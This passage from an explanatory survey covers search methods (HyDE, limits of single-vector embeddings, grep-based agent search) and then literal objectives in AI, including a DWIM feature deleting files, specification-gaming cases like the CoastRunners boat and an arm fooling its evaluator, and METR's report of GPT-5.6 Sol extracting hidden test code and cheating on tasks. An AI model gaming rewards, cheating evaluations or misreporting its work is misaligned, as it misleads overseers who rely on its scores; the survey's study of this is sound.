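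Belkin had objected that searchers usually can't describe the ideal document. HyDE uses a language model to describe it instead, one trained on text about many subjects that the searcher hasn't read about. If the planner at the aid agency explains that families need shelter before the rains and have only local materials, the model may write about woven walls and thatch. Its text would be much closer to Kirk's paper than her own words were.

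In Velev's tests, HyDE with Contriever as its encoder scored 0.498 on BEIR, compared with 0.464 for Contriever alone. On MS MARCO, which was scored with a different measure, HyDE got 0.302 and Contriever 0.337. Velev also tested query2doc, which adds a made-up document to the query and then searches with BM25. It scored 0.462 on BEIR, compared with 0.427 for BM25 alone, so a language model can also supply words that the searcher didn't think of.

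The made-up document has to be specific even when the request is vague. If the planner types only "prefabricated housing", the model will probably write about factory-made panels, because most texts on the subject describe them. The search then looks for documents about factories, and it may rank Kirk's paper even lower than a search using the planner's two words would.

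## The limits of embeddings and the return of word search, 2025 to 2026

HyDE changes the text that goes into the encoder, but the system still compares one embedding for the query with one for each document. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind studied how much a single embedding can represent, and found a simple task on which BM25 easily beat the best embedding models. In 2026 several groups tested AI agents that search files for literal text. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read their output and decide what to do next. On some hard questions, the agents that searched for literal text did better than agents that searched with embeddings.

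### How many dimensions an index needs

A search for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand should return books that may have little in common. Searchers could combine other categories in the same way, so a general search system may have to return almost any set of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a minimum number of dimensions (the numbers in each embedding) needed to do this.

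Suppose that a collection has n documents, and that for every set of k documents some query must rank exactly those k at the top. All embeddings have length 1, as in most current systems. Each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than each document outside it, where the margin γ leaves room for noise. The number of dimensions, d, then has to satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents in the collection.

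The proof compares the queries with each other. Take two different sets, S and T, with query embeddings uₛ and uₜ. S contains some document i that T lacks, and T contains some document j that S lacks. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

(uₛ − uₜ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of the two documents. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so uₛ and uₜ must be at least 2γ apart. This means that balls of radius γ around the queries never overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most [(1 + γ) ÷ γ]ᵈ small ones. Each set needs its own ball, so C(n, k) cannot exceed that number. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

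A collection of 100 documents has 4,950 possible sets of two. With γ = 0.1, the bound is log 4,950 ÷ log 11 = 8.51 ÷ 2.40 = 3.5, so the embeddings need at least four dimensions. The table gives some results for larger collections, again with γ = 0.1.

| Documents | Any 2 | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

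Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The bound is also only a minimum. To see how many dimensions training needs in practice, Weller and colleagues left out language and let a program adjust the vectors freely until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. For 100 documents this took about 18 dimensions, compared with the bound's minimum of four. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would cover all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 would cover all pairs from about 250 million.

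### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a test, LIMIT, for real embedding models. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. These pairs all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

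The embedding models struggled to get 20% of the relevant documents into their top 100 results. BM25 scored close to 100%, and a ColBERT-type model came in between. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents that were relevant to at least one query, the best embedding model's top two results still contained less than 60% of the relevant documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

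The test suits BM25 because the query and the right documents share a distinctive word. To remove this advantage, Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Every model did worse. The score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 38.9%, while BM25's fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most embedding models. LIMIT therefore gives no reason to expect word matching to cope with vocabulary mismatch any better than it did in the 1980s.

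### The dispute over the cause

The embedding models did better on LIMIT when they had more dimensions, and Weller and colleagues present the test as demonstrating the limit they had proved. To check whether the models had failed only because the text was unfamiliar, they trained one on similar questions, which raised its recall in the top ten from almost zero to only 2.8%.

But the bound is far too low to explain the scores. LIMIT requires only 1,000 different sets, and by the same proof three dimensions could be enough, since 11³ is 1,331. When the vectors could be set freely, 12 dimensions were enough for the version with 46 documents. The models in the test had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

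Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, are more optimistic about embeddings in general. They prove that for sets of k documents the best possible margin is about 1 ÷ (2√k), however many dimensions the embeddings have. For a collection of n documents, a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n ÷ k) is enough to achieve a margin of that order. This number grows slowly with the collection. For sets of ten, it increases by a factor of only 1.6 when the collection grows from a million documents to a billion.

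Their formula gives a best margin of about 0.05 for sets of 100, so no embedding of any size could provide the margin of 0.1 assumed in the last two columns of the table above.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with freely moving vectors. Weller and colleagues had used a contrastive loss like DPR's, which scores a query's relevant documents against all the others. With a sigmoid loss, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each query and document, document pairs needed only about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The estimate of 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions therefore depends heavily on the training method. Neither of these experiments used text, though, so the sigmoid loss may not help real models as much.

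Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether the problem lies in the encoder that turns queries into vectors. They kept the document embeddings fixed in each of 20 datasets from LIMIT, BRIGHT and BEIR. For every query, they used the known relevant documents to search for the vector that would rank those documents highest. The resulting recall shows how well the index could perform if every query had the best possible vector, which they call the index's geometric capacity.

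On nearly all the datasets, the document embeddings could support a recall of over 95%. This was true even for DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a set on COVID-19 with a median of 529 relevant documents per query. Real query encoders rarely got above 50% and were often below 25%. Further training taught them the training queries almost perfectly but helped little with new ones:

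| Test and model | Recall on training queries | Recall on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT, DistilBERT | 0.957 | 0.148 |
| BRIGHT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.982 | 0.245 |
| LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| LIMIT, GTE-ModernColBERT | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The last model is a ColBERT-type model. When a query names something a person likes, it can match that word directly to the same word in a document, while the other models have to learn where in the embedding space to put each new query.

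These results are good evidence that current models aren't limited by lack of room in the index, but weaker evidence that the query encoder is the cause. If a query has just one relevant document, the program can use that document's embedding as the query, and this works even if the embeddings are random. A high geometric capacity therefore doesn't show that the documents are arranged in a way that any encoder could learn to use. Wikum and colleagues also say that a different training set-up might narrow the gap.

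They also prove that learning a query encoder can be very hard even when a good one exists. In their invented task, a hidden rule turns a query into a code by checking whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. "Waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" differ by one word but can match completely different documents. A small neural network could apply the rule perfectly, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data, as common training methods roughly do, would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Ordinary algebra on the individual examples recovers the rule quickly, and real searches seldom work like this, so the proof shows only that such a barrier is possible.

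For some tasks, a single embedding does have to be impractically large. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) consider searches with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. A shopper might want a jacket that is waterproof or insulated, and also blue or green. A model of the ColBERT type can use one vector for each condition and one for each feature of the product. It takes the best match for each condition, which checks whether the product has any of the acceptable features, then adds up the matches, which favours products that meet every condition. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a family of such tasks, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of the multiple vectors grows only polynomially.

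They turned the idea into a test called ANDOR, which uses 50,000 invented products. Models with multiple vectors scored 2 to 10 times as high as those with one, and still about twice as high after training on the task. The gap remained in Jina Embeddings v4, which learns single-vector and multi-vector representations together.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a gap on LIMIT remains after training. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work, partly their own, as showing that training can close much of the gap. Wikum and colleagues cite the same work as finding that trained models fail to generalise.

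### Searching the files directly

An agent can avoid embeddings altogether. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe direct corpus interaction, in which the agent searches the documents without an index, using ordinary command-line programs. The main one is grep, which prints every line that contains a given string or pattern. In their example, an agent searches a copy of Wikipedia for "Spider-Man" and sees an article called "Spider-Man in film" among the matches. It then searches for that exact title and finds a passage about a script with James Cameron's name on it.

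The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The questions combine several clues. For example, one question asks for a band formed between 1970 and 1990 whose founder had a triple bypass and worked as a voice actor.

When both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one that searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B answered 69.0% of the questions correctly, and the one that searched the files directly answered 80.0%. The direct search also cost less in total, at $1,016 compared with $1,440. But the first agent ran in the benchmark's own harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results, while the second ran in Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The search method may therefore not account for the whole 11-point difference.

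Li and colleagues looked at the 176 questions that only the direct agent got right. For 34 of them, the other agent had found none of the documents it needed, but for 59 it had found them all. The direct agent's advantage came mostly from what it did after finding a document, such as searching inside it for a name and using that name in the next search.

A test with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions points the same way:

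| How the agent searched | Correct answers | Average share of relevant documents seen | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 42.8% | $0.053 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% | 56.7% | $0.050 |
| grep and reading files only | 61% | not reported | $0.036 |
| Full command line | 73% | 28.0% | $0.102 |

The agent with the full command line saw about half as many relevant documents as the one with embeddings, but answered many more questions correctly. One good document is often enough to answer a question when an agent can examine it closely.

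A separate group, An, Jung and colleagues (2026), found a smaller advantage in *Let Agents Design How They Search*. They ran the same small model on 800 of the questions, and direct search scored 71.6%, dense retrieval 62.6% and BM25 47.5%. Direct search therefore led dense retrieval by 9 points instead of 28. On four subjects from BRIGHT, direct search and dense retrieval were almost level, at 45.7 and 45.0.

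An and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, study the agent's failures and redesign its tools over ten rounds. The best design for BrowseComp-Plus kept direct search but added an index of titles and a tool that combines dense retrieval with BM25. For the question about the band, the agent searched for the whole question, identified the singer King Diamond as a candidate, checked the clues against the text about him, and confirmed when his band Mercyful Fate formed. This design scored 78.4%. Improving only the instructions raised the score to 75.6%, so a good part of the gain came from better advice on how to search.

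### Grep against vector search on 116 questions

Changes to the harness can matter as much as the choice between grep and embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long records of earlier conversations, for example about a user's preferences or the order of events. They tested ten combinations of model and harness, each with both grep and vector search (dense retrieval followed by reranking). The search tool either put the results straight into the agent's conversation or wrote them to a file that the agent had to open.

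| Model and harness | grep, in conversation | grep, in file | Vector, in conversation | Vector, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% | 72.4% |

Grep outscored vector search in all ten combinations when the results went into the conversation, but vector search scored higher in five when the results went to a file. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grep's score was 38 points lower with file output, even though it searched the same text. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from one harness to another changed its score with grep by 16 points.

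The name "grep" is also misleading for half of the combinations, because they used Chronos, the researchers' own harness. Chronos starts every run by giving the agent the top 15 results of a vector search, even when the agent can then use only grep, so its grep scores reflect both methods. In the five combinations with commercial harnesses, grep still won whenever the search results went into the conversation.

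A second experiment makes even that result less certain. Sen and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant conversation, and the largest setting used the same full records as the first experiment. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos, vector search now led grep by 92.2% to 89.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 81.9% with grep, up from 55.2% in the first experiment. The paper does not explain these differences between the experiments, which are larger than most of the gaps between the two search methods.

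The questions also suit literal search, because many answers are exact dates, counts or names mentioned in the conversation. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep would do better where the evidence is a paraphrase.

### Letting a language model write the missing words

*Embeddings vs. Grep*, by Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests what happens when a language model supplies the words that a query lacks. Each query describes a change to software, and the system has to find the source files that the programmer edited. The main test has 1,265 queries about ten projects written in Python. Some queries are carefully selected problem statements, and the others are raw text from pull requests, in which programmers submit a change with a title and a description.

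Rewording one request about pandas, a data analysis library, reversed which search method did better. The original title contains "DOC" and "docs", so BM25 ranked a documentation settings file first and the right file eighth, while dense retrieval ranked the right file first. After a language model reworded the request to describe the faulty behaviour, BM25 ranked the right file first and dense retrieval ranked it seventh.

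Earlier comparisons had exaggerated the advantage of embeddings in code search. An encoder can process only a limited amount of text, so testers had cut the files into pieces, and they had often made BM25 search the same pieces. When BM25 could search whole files, dense retrieval's lead on the problem statements fell from 0.121 to 0.034 in nDCG@10.

Xue and colleagues then gave a language model each query, without the answer, and asked it to list function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain. They added these terms to the query and searched with BM25 rather than grep, although they call the method generate-then-grep.

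| Source of the queries | Dense retrieval | BM25 | BM25 with the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

With the added words, BM25 scored higher than dense retrieval on all four sets, though only the lead on the problem statements was statistically significant. The same words helped dense retrieval much less. Search phrases in ordinary prose did not help BM25 catch up, so it needed the exact identifiers. The model may have learned many of these from the projects during training. The method still worked on changes submitted after the model's release, but identifiers in a company's private code might be harder to guess. BM25 also had a small advantage because its settings were chosen using the test queries.

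BM25 without the added words still beat dense retrieval on 21 to 24% of the queries in two of the sets. Using BM25 for only those queries would gain about 0.09 over using dense retrieval for everything. To choose between the methods, Xue and colleagues tried classifiers, language-model judges and about 30 versions of a program that picks a method for each query. The classifiers and judges did no better than chance. On 539 new queries, the best version of the program gained only 0.005 over fusing the two rankings, which was not a significant difference.

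Fusion was more dependable. On the new queries, dense retrieval scored 0.533, BM25 0.432 and their fusion 0.551. Generate-then-grep alone scored 0.534, only about the same as dense retrieval, but fusing the two gave the highest score, 0.578.

### The model interprets and the index stays literal

Earlier systems linked different wordings in advance, either in the index or in a table attached to it. A thesaurus lists a hut as a kind of housing, for example, and dense retrieval stores such links in the document embeddings. In direct search and generate-then-grep, a language model makes the link when someone asks a question. These methods can use an ordinary inverted index or no index at all.

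Suppose the planner at the aid agency tells an agent about the families, the coming rains and the lack of skilled builders. The agent might start with "prefabricated", find only factories, and then try "hut", "thatch" and "reed", which could lead it to Kirk's paper. Taylor's librarians worked in much the same way. HyDE also uses a language model, but only once, before there are any results, whereas an agent can learn a word from one document and use it in the next search.

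This eases the trade-off between recall and precision that Furnas and his colleagues found at Bell Laboratories. A person who tries many names for a thing soon tires of reading the irrelevant matches, but an agent can read the lines around each match and discard most of them. The search words are also visible, so if the search fails, the planner can see that the agent never tried "matting".

The agent still has to think of a word that the author used. Searching for synonyms of "accident" would not find the letter in the STAIRS collection that referred to the accident only as "the subject of your last letter". An agent that had read the previous letter could understand the reference, but it would need some reason to open the reply.

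### Costs, corpus size and where embeddings still lead

Direct search gets much more expensive and less accurate as the collection grows. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to BrowseComp-Plus and tested the stronger agent on 100 questions. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9. Cost and time more than doubled, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the runs ended because the agent had used up its allowance of tool calls. Without an index, grep has to read the files for every search, and a common word matches more lines in a larger collection.

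At web scale, then, another method has to narrow the collection before an agent searches it directly. DR-DCI, which An and colleagues included in their comparison, uses dense retrieval to fetch documents into a small workspace, where the agent searches them with command-line tools. It scored slightly higher than plain direct search on BrowseComp-Plus (73.1% versus 71.6%) but lower on BRIGHT (42.1 versus 45.7).

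In An and colleagues' test of direct search, the tools ran for an average of 42 seconds per question even on the original collection, not counting the model's own processing time. Generate-then-grep takes less computation but needs a call to a language model for every query. Xue and colleagues therefore recommend generate-then-grep for projects that people search rarely and an embedding index for those they search often.

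Embeddings also keep an advantage when the query and the document use different words and there is no time for a language model to suggest other words. In the code searches with raw pull requests, dense retrieval led BM25 by 0.059 to 0.125, even when BM25 could search whole files. Most of this lead came from finding more of the relevant files rather than ranking the first one higher.

When an agent does the searching, the choice of search tool may matter less than the choice of model. Xue and colleagues gave a coding agent 96 tasks and measured how often it edited exactly the right files. Switching between grep, a word index and an embedding index changed this rate by at most about 0.04. On 30 of the tasks, the rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four set-ups with three different language models.

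Such tests score whether an answer or edit is correct, and a few documents are enough to get it right. The lawyers who used STAIRS wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents. The small agent that answered 73% of its questions by direct search fell well short of that. It saw on average only 28% of the relevant documents, half the share that the agent with embeddings saw.

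## Literal objectives in AI systems, 1960 to 2026

An agent that can search files can usually change and delete them too. If it follows the words of a request but misses what the person wanted, the resulting action may be harder to correct than a bad list of documents. This concern is about as old as the Cranfield tests. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered what happens when people give a goal to a machine that works faster than they can follow.

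### The purpose put into a machine

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living organisms and machines. He pointed to programs that played draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had written them. The programmers chose which factors counted, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and the programs adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the record of games won and lost. Wiener wanted to refute the popular reassurance that people will always stay in control because nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in.

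Wiener thought that a learning machine might one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that destroyed the country. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

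He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

According to Wiener, the danger comes from combining an incompletely stated purpose with a machine that acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. With such a machine, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but being able to switch a machine off isn't enough, because the operator also has to know in time that something is wrong.

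### Do What I Mean

One response is to build a system that works out what its users mean. Warren Teitelman did this for users of Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research. In *History of Interlisp*, he recalls his annoyance at an error message about his misspelling of DIMENSION on line 70 of a program. He thought that if the computer could recognise the misspelled word, it should accept it and carry on. Later, when the keys of his teletype kept sticking and doubling letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood him, even without knowing what his program was for.

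He called his solution DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Teitelman dates it to 1970, though Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968. *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of an earlier manual, explains how it worked. When Lisp met a name it didn't recognise, it called DWIM instead of stopping. DWIM compared the name with a list of names that were likely in that context and chose the closest. Closeness rose with the length of the longer word and fell with the number of disagreements between the two, so roughly

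closeness = length of the longer word ÷ number of disagreements

"PRTTYPRNT" is missing two letters of "PRETTYPRINT", which gives 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5. "CS" is also missing two letters of "CONS", but gives only 4 ÷ 2 = 2. DWIM didn't count a doubled letter or a single swap of neighbouring letters as a disagreement. If two names were equally close to the typed word, as "CONS" and "COND" are to "CONZ", it made no correction.

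In the manual's example, a user writes a function to calculate factorials. He misspells two names, types 8 and 9 instead of brackets because he missed the shift key, and adds an extra bracket. When he runs the function on the number 3, DWIM intervenes five times and the program prints the right answer, 6.

Users could run DWIM in TRUSTING mode, in which it made most corrections without prompting them, or in CAUTIOUS mode, in which it prompted them before changing their programs. Even in CAUTIOUS mode, it made most corrections if the user did not respond within a set time. Teitelman writes that people would start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

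The manual claims, from experience with about fifty users, that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, and that a wrong one did no harm because the original error would have stopped the program anyway and the user could undo the change. A footnote gives one exception, which had not yet happened, where a correction starts a destructive computation before the user can interrupt it.

The Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and folklore, reports such a case in its entry *DWIM*. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. A programmer there typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the system changed the command to "delete *", displayed a message saying so, and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The story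 may be embellished, but the failure is plausible.

The two commands differ by one character out of nine, so by the manual's measure they are closer than "PRTTYPRNT" and "PRETTYPRINT". The command interpreter may have used a different measure. Either way, spelling is no guide to how similar the commands' consequences are. DWIM had a safeguard against harmful consequences in at least one situation. To repair a certain bracket error, it had to run an expression again, and it asked the user first unless the functions involved were on a list of safe ones.

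The programmer at PARC had also typed exactly what he meant. There were no backup files to delete, so the right action was to do nothing, as a literal system would have done. DWIM caused his loss by treating the failure to find a match as evidence of a typing error. That is a good guess for an unknown function name but a poor one for a file pattern, which can be correct and still match nothing.

### Specification gaming and the boat race

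Most later examples involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward is a number calculated by a rule the designer writes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by then.

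The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

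OpenAI explained that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Google had used clicks in much the same way.

In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. To rule this out, the reward would also have to include two conditions that a person giving the instruction aloud would not mention: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

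A surprising solution can be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a famous move against Lee Sedol by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move surprised experts, but it helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted. In both cases training found an unusual way to score well. The move counts as a success and the flipped block as a failure only because of what the designers intended.

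OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having agents imitate people or learn from people's ratings of their behaviour. Rating an outcome is often easier than specifying it in advance, just as the lawyers who used STAIRS could recognise a relevant document that their queries had missed. But ratings are also a proxy, and one agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the human evaluator to have succeeded.

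### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

The same problem affected a test in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that a 50% time horizon is an estimate of how long people would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not of how long the model can run.

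METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, in order to score better. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

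| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Values as high as 270 hours are far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures gives the narrowest interval, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so a recorded failure is weak evidence about its ability. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

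*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal description that helps explain the gap. It calls a reward consequentialist when the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the outcome came about. The designer's true reward is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. A scorer that checks only whether a submission passes the tests is consequentialist, so it would give full marks to an attempt that passed by cheating. METR's rules also cover the method, so someone has to inspect how the model reached its answer.

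METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI has itself acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

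### Inverse reward design

If designers can't write down everything they want, an agent could treat the reward they do write down as evidence of what they intend. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later encounters lava, the reward she wrote contains no penalty for driving through it.

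The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass, which she tested, but not about lava, because a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

To turn this into a formula, describe each route by its features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the route's score, w · φ. Let s be the weights that Alice states, M the environment she designs for, and φₛ the average features of the routes that the robot takes in M when it follows s. If w is what she really wants, the probability that she states s is

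P(s | w, M) ∝ e^(β × w · φₛ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The setting β expresses how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. When it is zero, her choice is random, and as it grows she becomes more certain to choose the best reward available. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w · φₛ) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the stated reward. Z(w) is the sum of e^(β × w · φ) over all the rewards Alice could have stated, using the behaviour each would have produced. It corrects for weights that make every route look good. If w gives a high score whatever Alice states, a high score for the reward she did state is weak evidence for w.

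*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the true reward doesn't have to be among the rewards the designer could have stated. For example, she might have no way to refer to lava.

### The lava example in numbers

A small invented map shows the calculation. The stated weights, from an experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, are 1 for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. Lava has no weight, so it counts as 0. In training, two routes lead to the target. The dirt route crosses six squares of dirt, and the grass route crosses two of dirt and four of grass. The robot takes the route with the higher score.

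To keep the sum short, this example assumes that β is 1 and that Alice could have stated only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. The table lists four possibilities for what she really wants, all equally likely at the start.

| What Alice may want | Score of dirt route | Score of grass route | Chance that she states her actual reward | Probability after the inference |
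|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated weights | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 31% |
| The same, but lava is −5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 31% |
| The same, but lava is +5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 31% |
| The same, but grass is +0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.17 | 7% |

The figure 0.77 is e^1.6 ÷ (e^1.6 + e^0.4). Someone who liked grass would probably have stated the other reward, so the probability that Alice likes grass drops to 7%. The three possibilities for lava remain equally likely, including the one that Alice literally stated.

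The robot now goes to a new map. One route crosses five squares of dirt and one of lava, and the other crosses four of dirt and two of grass.

| What Alice may want | Score of lava route | Score of grass route |
|---|---|---|
| The stated weights | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Lava is −5 | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| Lava is +5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Grass is +0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Worst case | −3.5 | 1.0 |

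A literal robot drives through the lava because that route scores 1.5 and the route over the grass scores 1.0. A robot that averages over the possible values of lava also drives through it, since the good and bad values cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the better worst case, which is the one over the grass. Comparing worst cases requires a common zero point, and of the options they tested, the average behaviour in training worked best. Using it here would subtract 1.6 from every score and leave the decision unchanged.

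They tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that used the inference and planned for the worst case avoided the lava far better than robots that followed the stated reward. In a harder version, the robots received only 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. Those using the inference still avoided lava when the designer had based the reward directly on those numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or targets. Robots that followed the stated reward were misled when the classifier mistook lava for a target. The inference became harder because the behaviour being explained depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

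The method can also reduce specification gaming. In one test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on the new map one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The stated reward relied on one sensor, although a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. Because the robot planned for the worst case, it went to a target that both sensors registered as a target.

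This caution would also have made the robot avoid the unfamiliar squares if they had been a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be an important way to deal with this. Their method also has to work out the best behaviour for many possible rewards, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated world. It can't recover what the designer wants if that lies outside the rewards it considers. The tests used simulated designers with a simple pattern of mistakes, so they don't show how well the method would interpret rewards written by real people.

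Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice studied such inferences, which depend on what else the speaker could have said. Inverse reward design interprets the designer's stated reward in light of what else she could have stated and what she had in front of her at the time. DWIM used the context of an error to find likely names, but only to decide which one the user had meant to type.

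### From need, query and index to goal, instruction and measure

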